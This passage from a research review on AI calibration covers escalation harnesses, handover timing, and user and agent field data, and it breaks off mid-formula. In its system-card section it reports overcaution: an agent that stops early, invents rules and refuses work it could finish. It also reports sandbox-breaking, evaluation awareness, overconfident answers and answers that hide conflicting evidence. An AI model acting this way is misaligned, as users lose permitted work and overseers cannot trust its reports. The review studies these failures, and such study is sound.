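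An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. Ability is the sum of a score for the language model and a score for the software around it, so the method can predict the success of untested combinations. For a new task, Ge and colleagues estimate difficulty from its description, the code it concerns, the correct solution and the tests. These estimates predicted success on new tasks significantly better than the agent's average success rate did. But an engineer with an open fault has no correct solution to give the method, so its predictions would probably be less accurate for her than on benchmark tasks.

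## Experiments on agents that retry, escalate or stop

A harness can use an agent's confidence to decide whether to retry, escalate or stop, but low confidence alone isn't enough to determine the best choice. Suppose a calibrated agent reports a 40% chance of fixing each of two software faults. On the first fault, its attempts vary, and a second attempt still has a 40% chance if the first fails, so allowing one retry raises the chance of a fix to 64%. On the second, 40% is the chance that the agent has understood the fault. If it hasn't, every attempt will fail, so retrying won't help.

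Lin and colleagues therefore argue that a useful signal should estimate whether intervening now would change the outcome, rather than how likely the run is to fail.

| Choice | What the harness needs to estimate |
|---|---|
| Search instead of relying on memory | How much likelier the answer is to be right after a search |
| Retry | The chance that a new attempt succeeds, given that the last one failed |
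| Ask the user | Whether the user's reply would change what the agent does |
| Pass to a stronger model | How much likelier that model is to succeed from this point |
| Pass to a person | The same for the person, less the cost of her time |
| Stop | Whether any other choice is worth its cost |

Experiments on escalation tend to measure only the agent's own chance of failure, and use it as a stand-in for these quantities.

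### Passing a decision to a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight models escalate at the right times, using decisions with recorded outcomes. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose to act on it or pass the decision to a person. In most runs, the researchers also gave the model a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, such as the share of applicants with similar credit scores who got their loans.

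In other runs, they left out the hint and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did when told that a prediction was 85% accurate, they took its confidence to be 85%. By this measure, average confidence ranged from 76% to 97% across the models, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with 80% confidence and 78% accuracy, but it was up to 38 points underconfident about loans and up to 27 points overconfident about toxic comments. Adjusting its confidence by the same amount on every task would have made one of these errors worse.

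The researchers then restored the hint and told two models that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for an escalation, so the best policy was to act only when accuracy was above 75%. The table gives the share of choices that matched this policy.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
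| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even with the probability, the costs and time to reason, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about once in eight times.

Training worked much better. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and applied the threshold rule at various cost ratios. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

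When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly from there. It still matched the best policy about 84% of the time overall, because at extreme cost ratios almost any estimate leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, it matched only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught the model a calculation that a harness could do in one line of code, but the model still lacked a good estimate of its own accuracy.

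### A gate between a weak agent and a strong one

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) looks for that missing signal in the agent's activations. A cheap open model operates a computer through its screen, and the harness passes the task to Claude Opus 5 when the cheap model's activations resemble those from its past failures. A separate copy of Opus 5, the Manager, divides each task into subgoals and checks screenshots to see whether the agent has completed them.

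The method works as follows.

1. The weak agent attempts a set of practice tasks alone. The harness stores its final-layer activations after it reads each task and after it writes each action. It labels the first kind by whether the task succeeded, and the second by whether the Manager judged the subgoal complete. If the Manager reached no verdict, the label is the result of the whole task.
2. For new activations h, the harness calculates a score, u(h) = (distance from past successes)² − (distance from past failures)². Each distance runs to the average of the group, and counts a difference for less in directions where activations normally vary a lot. A higher score means that h is closer to the failures.
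3. Before the weak agent acts, the harness scores its activations for the task. If the score exceeds a first threshold, Opus does the whole task.
4. Otherwise the weak agent starts work, and the harness scores every action. The first time a score exceeds a second threshold, Opus takes over with the instruction, the current screenshot and a record of recent steps. It keeps control until the end.
5. After the handover, the weak model reads Opus's progress every three steps and proposes an action, which the harness scores but does not carry out. If the score is in the range of the highest tenth from practice, the harness discards Opus's next action and makes it reconsider with more reasoning. It does this at most six times per task.

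An engineer sets the thresholds by choosing what share of tasks to hand over. If p is the total share and p₀ the share to hand over at the start, the second gate must catch

(p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

of the tasks that remain. To hand over 50% in total and 20% at the start, it must catch 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%, of the rest. The harness therefore sets the second threshold so that 37.5% of the remaining practice tasks had at least one action above it.

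The gates only rank tasks and actions, so they need discrimination but not calibration. Because no part of the procedure produces a probability of success, an engineer can choose how often the agent escalates, but not the risk of failure at which it does so.

Wang and colleagues tested four weak agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They compared LEASH with a harness that hands over the same share of tasks at random.

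| Weak agent | Success alone | Share handed over | Random, same share | Random, same cost | LEASH | LEASH cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 45% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 67.2% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 64% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 43% | 55.4% | 60.8% | 66.0% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 51% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 69.9% | $0.36 |

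For comparison, under fixed policies that used one model throughout, Opus 5 succeeded on 72.9% of tasks at $0.51 per task, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 59.2% at $0.40.

LEASH costs more than random routing for the same share of handovers, so it is fairer to compare them at equal cost. Wang and colleagues report that comparison only for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The other figures in that column are linear interpolations between the result of random routing and the result of always using Opus. At equal cost, LEASH leads by 9 points for one agent and by roughly 3.5 to 5 points for the others. By the same calculation, two earlier methods that the researchers tried with EvoCUA-8B did no better than random routing. StepWise reached 58.4%, where random routing at the same cost would have reached about 58.7%, and Progress Advantage reached 63.0%, where random routing would have reached about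 63.1%.

Even the 9-point lead may be partly luck. The percentages imply 262 test tasks, so Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with LEASH beat Opus alone by two tasks. Without the last step of the method, in which Opus reconsiders, success was 67.9%, or 15 tasks fewer. That step amounts to a test of retrying a single action, but the harness made Opus reconsider in only five of those 15 tasks. It never intervened in the other ten, so the improvement there was presumably variation between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the step's effect. Without the step, the lead over random routing at equal cost is about 4 points, in line with the other agents.

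One would expect a small lead from this signal. Before the work started, the score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.75 for Nemotron-3 and 0.60 for Qwen3.8-27B. Token probabilities did better for Qwen3.8-27B, with an AUROC of 0.67. For single actions, the score's AUROC was 0.61 for Nemotron-3 and 0.58 for Qwen3.8-27B. Using 99 practice tasks instead of 40 raised the AUROC at the start from 0.70 to 0.77 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

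Another problem is that the score estimates whether the weak agent will fail, not whether Opus would do better. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, no rule using the same activations could catch more of the weak agent's failures at the start for a given share of handovers. But handing over the tasks with the highest scores gives the most successes only if the benefit of a handover rises with the score. If those tasks are too hard for Opus as well, the harness spends its budget on handovers that don't help.

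A strong model can also take over a single step. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, consider a small model on a local device and a larger model in the cloud. The harness gets the next action from the larger model when the small model gave low probabilities to the tokens of its own action. Farzaneh and Simeone argue that long reasoning can hide this uncertainty, because the small model becomes increasingly confident in an action it has already settled on, even a poor one. Their method therefore uses a probe to detect when the choice has settled, ends the reasoning there, and then measures uncertainty.

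Farzaneh and Simeone choose the thresholds for stopping and for asking together, by testing many pairs on past tasks. If future tasks resemble the past ones, a pair that passes has at least a 90% probability of keeping average success above a chosen minimum and requests to the cloud below a chosen maximum. If no pair passes, the small model works alone, which keeps requests below the maximum but may not achieve the minimum success rate. On three of their four benchmarks, the method cut reasoning by 43% to 65% compared with methods that calibrated only the requests.

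### When to hand over partway through an answer

The timing of a handover matters as well as the choice of task. On the tasks that LEASH escalated most often, success was 64.6% at $0.67 per task with LEASH's own handover times, and 60.4% at $0.79 when the researchers shuffled those times. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats timing as a problem in optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics about when to stop gathering evidence and act.

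A small model writes an answer of T tokens. After each token, a program updates b, its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. Let a wrong answer cost 1, each further token κ and a handover γ, and let the large model be right with probability q. Handing over after token t then costs γ + (1 − q) on average, and finishing costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b). Handing over is cheaper when

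b < q − γ + (T − t)κ.

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, κ is 0.002 and T is 40. The threshold is about 83% after the first token and 75% after the last. The small model starts with only a 60% chance of being right, so this rule hands over 62% of questions at the first token. The rule doesn't account for the option of waiting, although the penalty for another token is tiny and that token may show whether the answer is going well.

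The best policy takes waiting into account. A program computes it backwards from the last token, at each point comparing an immediate handover with writing one more token and acting optimally from then on. In the simulation, the policy's threshold stays between 2% and 8% until the last token, where it jumps to 75%. Shaikh proves that the best policy always sets a threshold for each token if the evidence from different tokens is independent given whether the answer will be right. He accepts that this independence assumption is false for real text.

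He also proves a bound on the cost of a bad estimate. At the simple threshold above, using the program's estimate instead of the true probability adds at most

average of |estimated b − true b|

to the expected cost. If the estimates are off by five points on average, the extra cost is at most 5% of the cost of an error. At any other threshold, the bound needs a second term, because the two choices no longer cost the same there. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the true probability 49% and the estimate 51%. The small model finishes, at an expected cost of 0.51, when a handover would have cost 0.25. An error of two points has cost 0.26. So the neat version of the bound applies only to a rule that performs poorly in Shaikh's own simulation.

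Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better routing rule, but the bound doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The "true" probability in the bound is the best estimate possible from the available evidence. If that evidence is worthless, a program that always reports the model's overall success rate has no excess cost under the bound, even though a constant figure can't show which questions to hand over. Shaikh warns that a low ECE is not enough and recommends the Brier score, but his Brier version of the bound also measures only the distance from that best estimate. Better evidence could help far more than closing that distance.

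In the simulation, the best policy got 96.0% of answers right at a cost of 0.111 per question, compared with 90.1% at 0.150 for always using the large model. Shaikh points out that the policy can beat the large model only because the simulated large model is equally good at easy and hard questions. A constant threshold, tuned in advance, did almost as well as the full calculation (95.8% at the same cost).

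Shaikh tested only a constant threshold on real models, so all the evidence for the changing threshold comes from simulation. He used 257 short Python problems and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the problems and the large one 80.9%. The constant-threshold policy handed 37% of problems to the large model, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% overall. It generated about 30% fewer tokens than waiting for the small model to finish before deciding, though this comparison gives tokens from both models equal weight.

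The test also shows that handing over a problem the small model would fail does not always help. The small model failed 97 problems, and the large model could solve only 54 of them. An agent that predicted the small model's failures perfectly and handed over every one would still have wasted 43 handovers.

### Noticing a conflict and telling the user

An agent that searches instead of relying on memory still has to act on what it finds. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that a model had answered confidently but wrongly from memory, so a search was likely to contradict the model's answer. They ran five combinations of model and harness on three benchmarks of long research questions. GPT-5 read the records and judged whether the agent noticed a conflict and whether a wrong final answer expressed any uncertainty. The researchers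 also checked whether an agent that noticed a conflict made a new tool call and then finished properly.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the best at noticing conflicting evidence, scoring 90 out of 100 on the BrowseComp benchmark on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. It followed up on 38% of the conflicts it noticed, and none of its wrong answers admitted uncertainty. OpenHands with GPT-5 admitted uncertainty in only 1.6% of its wrong answers on the MoNaCo benchmark. A person who reads only the final answer would not learn that the agent had found contrary evidence.

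Sun and colleagues report that the more accurate combinations of model and harness tended to follow up and admit uncertainty less. This finding comes from a handful of agents that differ in both model and harness, and one result is based on only 11 questions. GPT-5's verdicts matched the majority of three human judges in only 70% to 72% of a sample, although the judges often disagreed with each other.

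Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt asking agents to name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, this raised the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7%, but lowered its accuracy from 30.1% to 23.2%. The agent could evidently express doubt when asked. But because the measure covers only wrong answers, an agent that added a warning to every answer would score 100%. Warnings are useful to a harness or a reader only if they are rarer on right answers, and Sun and colleagues did not measure that. They also propose giving agents an explicit action for abstaining or escalating, so that doubts raised early in a run are not lost by the end, but they have not tested one.

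### Agents that rely on other agents

An agent that delegates work has to decide how far to trust somebody else's answer. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with a partner who sometimes fails. They specified how the partner behaves in each scenario, along with the penalties for checking and for making an error. The model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over, and sees some of the results in between. Because the rules are complete, the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point.

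GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna in 74.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%. Most models changed their behaviour sensibly when a partner failed, but often chose more protection than the risk justified.

The models also ran tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to test neither of two partners, yet Sonnet 5 ran a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all the models, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have led to a better decision later. In one scenario, six of the seven models ran a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of 42.

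Delegating a job to a partner reveals whether that partner can do it. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more at the time but gave the model information it could use later. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice every time, Sonnet 5 once and Haiku 4.5 never. Yet Sonnet 5 bought the information in all seven matching scenarios that offered it as a formal audit. It seems to account for the value of information when a scenario presents it as checking, but not when the same information comes from ordinary work.

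Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities of each partner's condition in 24 scenarios, which amounts to perfectly calibrated confidence. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones, so each gained one correct decision overall. The numbers are small and most decisions were already correct, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar weakness in models that knew both the probability and the costs. An agent, like a person, can fail to make good use of another agent's confidence even when that confidence is accurate.

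### How much the model's own signal adds

Shaikh's Python problems allow a rough comparison between a model's own confidence and an outside check, because each problem has tests that determine whether a program is correct. If the harness let the small model finish, ran these tests, and handed over exactly the problems whose programs failed, it would hand over almost the same share as the confidence policy did.

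| How the harness chooses what to hand over | Share handed over | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% | 69% |
| By the small model's confidence | 37% | 75% |
| By running the tests | 38% | 83% |

Choosing by confidence gains 5.5 points over a random choice, and choosing by the tests gains 14, so confidence provides about two-fifths of the tests' benefit. This comparison overstates the value of tests, because the same tests define success. An engineer's tests for a new fault would miss some errors, and she may have no tests at all.

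In the LEASH experiments, most of the improvement came from having a stronger model available. Success with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose by 36 points, from 37.4% to 73.7%, and random handovers at the same cost would have achieved 27 of those points. The other nine don't come entirely from the weak model's own signal, because the score learns to recognize failure partly from the Manager's verdicts on screenshots. An agent with the Manager but no handovers costs $0.14 per task, a third of LEASH's total.

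A failed test also shows only that the last attempt was wrong, not whether another would be any better, and an agent that has misunderstood a fault can fail the same test indefinitely. Confidence can be used earlier, since tests need a finished program and the confidence policy stopped less than a third of the way through on average. Where good tests exist, an agent's confidence is therefore most useful for abandoning early the attempts that the tests would have rejected.

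## Observations of assistants and agents in use

Researchers running an experiment usually know whether the model was right, because they choose questions with known answers or programs with tests. Records of real use show what people do when they ask their own questions and face the consequences, and what agents do with work that somebody needs. But these records seldom show whether an answer was right or what the user believed. If the woman with the painkiller reads the model's answer and types "thanks", the log doesn't show whether she then takes the tablet or calls a pharmacist.

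### How often users question an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the message the user sent next. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier. Some are chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity that people shared publicly, and the rest are ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute. A language model labelled replies as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), challenging if the user disputed the answer, and accepting if the user simply carried on.

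About three-quarters of the replies responded to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Of these, 28.7% checked or challenged it. This figure leaves out users who closed the chat and looked elsewhere, and counts those who looked elsewhere and then carried on as accepting, so it doesn't measure how often users doubted an answer. A human reviewer agreed with the model's labels for 89% of sampled checks and 92% of sampled challenges, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

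Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without certain features, adjusting for topic, chatbot and answer length. A ratio of 1.10 in the table means that when the feature was present, users checked 10% more answers for each one they accepted.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
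| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

If users check ten answers for every fifty they accept when the model doesn't hedge, they would check eleven for every fifty when it does. This small difference doesn't show that hedges have little effect. Chatbots may hedge more, or less, on questions that users would have checked anyway. The researchers also detected hedges with a list of phrases, so they counted effective and ineffective wording together, and Kim and colleagues found in an experiment that the exact wording mattered. A hedge could also lead someone to ask a pharmacist, which wouldn't show up in the chat.

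In conversations about technical problems, users checked slightly more (1.08) and challenged less (0.86) when an answer was worded uncertainly. Perhaps a tentative diagnosis prompts users to ask questions and gives them less to dispute. Overall, the features of an answer predicted the type of reply poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.59 for the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation.

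Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the top tenth questioned about 71% or more of the answers. Most of the repeated questioning came from differences between conversations, such as the task or the person. The order of the messages, which would matter if catching one error made users doubt everything afterward, accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of it.

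Answers often gave users little help in checking them. About 31.9% of answers appealed to an outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since only about two-thirds of the appeals in a small sample were genuine. The second may be too low, since the saved records might not include links that users saw on screen. Still, a phrase like "studies show" can make an answer sound better supported without identifying a study the reader could look up.

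### What users report about hallucinations

Surveys can reveal beliefs that logs don't capture. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people online, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, mostly open-ended questions for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had noticed hallucinations and 14% weren't sure whether they had.

When asked how hallucinations affected their trust, 49% of survey participants reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of that loss happened during the survey, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now felt insecure. The figures therefore partly measure how people react to learning about hallucinations, not only how hallucinations had affected their trust in ordinary use.

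About 11% described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One participant trusted the information completely if an error would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. Under the threshold rule, higher stakes require a more reliable answer but don't make a given answer less reliable. The participant's behaviour may still be sensible if the percentages express readiness to act.

Ryser and colleagues call this kind of adjustment calibrated trust, but they didn't compare anyone's trust with how often the model was right. Among people who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by their poor content. Someone relying on that sign would miss a well-written false answer and couldn't report it in a survey. The researchers also consider their results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, which is doubtful because they recruited through their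 university, LinkedIn and email.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. Users also interrupted it more often, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's requests. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

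Experienced users interrupted Claude more often but also gave it more freedom. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of Claude's turns, where a turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. New users let Claude act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic infers that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The post compares approvals and interruptions by user experience, but not Claude's questions.

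Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", though Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The warning deserves more weight than the claim, because the number of questions does not show whether they were needed. Suppose an agent would fail 40 of 100 complex tasks without help, and it asks a question on 20 of the 100. All 20 could be tasks it would have failed. If it picked the 20 at random, on average only eight would be, and it would disturb the user needlessly on the other twelve. The count is 20 in both cases. An agent that could recognise complex tasks, but not which of them it would fail, would also ask more often as complexity rose.

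The reasons for stopping also have little to do with confidence as a probability of success.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
| To collect test output or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
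| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could manage alone from there | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, by hand | 7% |
| To have the user approve an action first | 11% | They now wanted something different | 5% |

None of the five most common reasons Claude paused is that it expected to fail. Claude may have offered some choices because it was unsure which approach would work, but an agent without a password has to ask for it however confident it is in its code. The product itself causes some pauses. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the software asks permission to run commands or edit files, and has a planning mode in which it behaves much like a chatbot. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous requests, so the number of questions partly depends on how strongly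 the company encouraged them.

Interruptions are also an unreliable record of errors. Some users stopped Claude because it was slow or because they already had what they needed, and at least some of that work must have been going well. Users who let Claude finish may also have missed mistakes.

The same study covers nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Anthropic treats this as an upper estimate because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement. The share was 67% for complex work and 87% for the simplest. So people are least likely to read an agent's warning on the tasks where they probably need it most.

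### Developers' own figures

Developers publish a system card with each major model, which describes how the model behaved in their tests and sometimes in monitored use. The findings here are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check most of them.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was in fact unsure of. This matches the gap between internal signals and stated confidence in smaller open models. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra wrong answers slightly outnumbered the extra right ones, which is a bad result wherever errors are especially harmful.

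*Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, ranked first on AA-Omniscience for factual recall but 15th for declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. This outside test suggests that Mythos 5 also tended to answer rather than decline.

The newest card describes the opposite fault in an agent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users", 2026) gives figures from the card. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. On medium and hard coding tasks, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions,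 compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

Users had also complained about unfinished work. An Anthropic representative suggested that, on long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it could do. If so, a harness that treated every stop as a sign of low confidence would send an engineer many tasks the agent could have finished. Anthropic's further tests indicated that changing the instructions and the harness can reduce the early stops, which also suggests that the stops don't simply reflect the model's ability.

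An agent that stops early and says so wastes time, but one that reports success instead could lead an engineer to release broken software. The figures in the news report don't separate these cases, so they don't show how often agents falsely report success. An engineer would most want to know that rate before she stopped reading the agent's patches.

The same card also covers Mythos 5.2 as an aid to experts working on biological problems. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. "Calibrated" is used more loosely here than in the rest of the evidence, because nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes. Still, a scientist who trusted the model's judgment of novelty could waste months.

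Models may behave differently in these tests than in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both 5.2 versions voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of one set of audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. Cheema argues that the card gives little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might admit uncertainty more readily than it does with customers.

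### Records that would link confidence to outcomes

Field evidence is better for agents than for chat assistants. Claude Code's logs cover work from the request to the result, including when the agent stopped and when the user stepped in, while chat logs usually end before the user decides anything. Coding work also produces results that someone can test later. However, other researchers can reanalyse the chat collections, whereas only Anthropic can examine its Claude Code sessions, and even its own researchers can't read them directly, for privacy reasons.

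Neither kind of record shows whether confidence was accurate. Anthropic's closest evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and models that review patches tend to approve too many bad ones. The study also did not compare successes with any measure of Claude's confidence.

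A useful record would include the model's confidence before the outcome was known, what the user or harness did next, and a judgment of the result by someone other than the model. A thousand marked answers would be enough to cover ten levels of confidence, because with a hundred at each level, the observed share of right answers would usually fall within six to ten percentage points of the true share. A thousand answers to drug questions, marked by pharmacists, would be more informative about calibration than half a million unmarked replies.

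Showing that a model's confidence improves decisions would require an experiment. A chat service could display the confidence to a random half of consenting users and ask both halves a week later what they had done. For a coding agent, an engineer could copy the project whenever the agent stopped to ask a question, let it continue on the copy without a reply, answer the question in the original, and test both versions. The agent was asking too often if the copies usually passed, but its questions were worth the interruption if the copies failed and the originals passed.

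## Arguments over whether better calibration favours assistance or autonomy

Nobody has yet collected the records linking confidence to outcomes that would show whether better calibration helps advisors or agents more. Arguments about it therefore rely on what each does with a confidence figure. Four such arguments give different answers, and each has a serious objection.

### One signal for two uses

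The simplest argument is that better calibration favours neither use. A hedge in a chat reply and an agent's decision to search the web both depend on an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, so improving that estimate improves both. The two uses differ only in whether a reader or the agent's harness receives the estimate.

Yona and colleagues come close to this view when they treat the uncertainty a model communicates to users as the control layer in an agent. They argue that tools solve a storage problem, because the model no longer has to contain every fact, but create a control problem. The agent still has to decide when its own knowledge is enough, how far to trust a page that contradicts it, and when to stop. Without a confidence signal, the harness has to rely on crude rules based on things like the type of question. It might search for every date, even those the model always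 gets right.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness, because an agent with a good search engine may score well even if it can't identify which questions need a search. Yona and colleagues suggest penalising an agent for looking up facts it could state correctly without searching, or for accepting a source that contradicts those facts, even when its final answer is right.

The objection is that the two uses need different estimates. A reader needs an estimate of whether this answer is right, while a harness often needs an estimate of whether a long task will succeed or whether a retry would help. Faithful uncertainty, as Yona and colleagues define it, measures whether the model would give the same answer again. That is useful for deciding when to search, but it doesn't show whether a patch works, because an agent can write the same faulty patch ten times. Wu and colleagues found that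 training on mathematics improved confidence estimates on factual questions, but going from answering questions to repairing software is a much bigger step.

Developers may also have less reason to show the confidence signal to users. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may take hedging for incompetence. They reply that a model can flag a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging the rest. Still, a developer who worries about annoying customers could use the signal in agents, where no customer sees it, and leave it out of the chat service, in which case only the agents would benefit.

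### Readers who cannot check an answer

The case for advisors assumes that confidence is most useful to someone who has no better way of finding errors. A coding agent can run tests on its patch, and in Shaikh's Python experiment, tests were a much better guide than confidence when deciding what to hand over. The woman with the painkiller can't safely test the answer on herself, so better confidence should help her more. Yona and colleagues add that users find it harder to verify outputs as models become more sophisticated, so readers may need honest confidence more in future.

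However, someone who can't check an answer often can't act on a warning either. The readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had no better answer to choose, whereas the woman can call a pharmacist. Confidence is therefore most useful to people who can check any one answer but not all of them.

Much of what agents do fits that description too. An agent can't run a test to learn whether a customer will find an email offensive, or whether somebody still needed a file it deleted, and by the time it finds out, the harm may be done. So the argument shows that advisors gain more from better calibration than coding agents with good tests do, but not that they gain more than agents in general.

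### Software that follows the rule

The argument for autonomy is that better calibration is worth more to an agent than to a human user, for two reasons. A harness compares the model's confidence figure directly with a threshold, so all of the improvement reaches the decision, whereas people who read ordinary explanations miss most of the model's signal. And if an agent works overnight with nobody reviewing its actions, the figure may be the only safeguard against a bad patch.

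But a harness gains very little by following a confidence figure exactly if the figure is poor. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished patches, the models' confidence separated good patches from bad ones only slightly better than chance. A fixed rule also repeats its mistakes. If the agent is overconfident about database faults, the harness will accept bad patches for all of them, whereas a thousand human readers would make different mistakes.

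The lack of review is also partly the engineer's choice. She can require tests or approve risky actions herself, and each safeguard leaves fewer errors for the confidence figure to help catch. The argument is strongest for actions that are hard to test and too numerous for anyone to approve.

### When it pays to see the weak spots

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses an economic model to show why confidence need not be most valuable where other safeguards are weakest, contrary to what both of these arguments suggest. He starts from the premise that an AI tool can do one task perfectly and fail at another that looks almost the same.

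He compares such a tool to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the tool can do correctly, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so that the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across spends a fifth of the distance on short spans and four-fifths on long ones. The average span under her feet is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

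If she accepts an average span of at most 6 metres, she should not use the bridge, although an engineer who averaged the spans would call it safe. This is the inspection paradox. Long spans take up more room, so people land in them more often. A benchmark that gives every area of knowledge equal weight can make a tool look better than it is in the same way.

If she can see the pylons, she uses the 2-metre spans and avoids the 8-metre ones, so a tool she would have refused becomes useful for a fifth of her tasks. If a developer instead doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. All of them are now within her limit, so seeing the pylons doesn't help her.

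In the full model, the tool's known tasks lie at random points along a line, and its expected error on any other task depends on where the task falls between the two nearest points. Using the tool pays

1 − (expected error / q),

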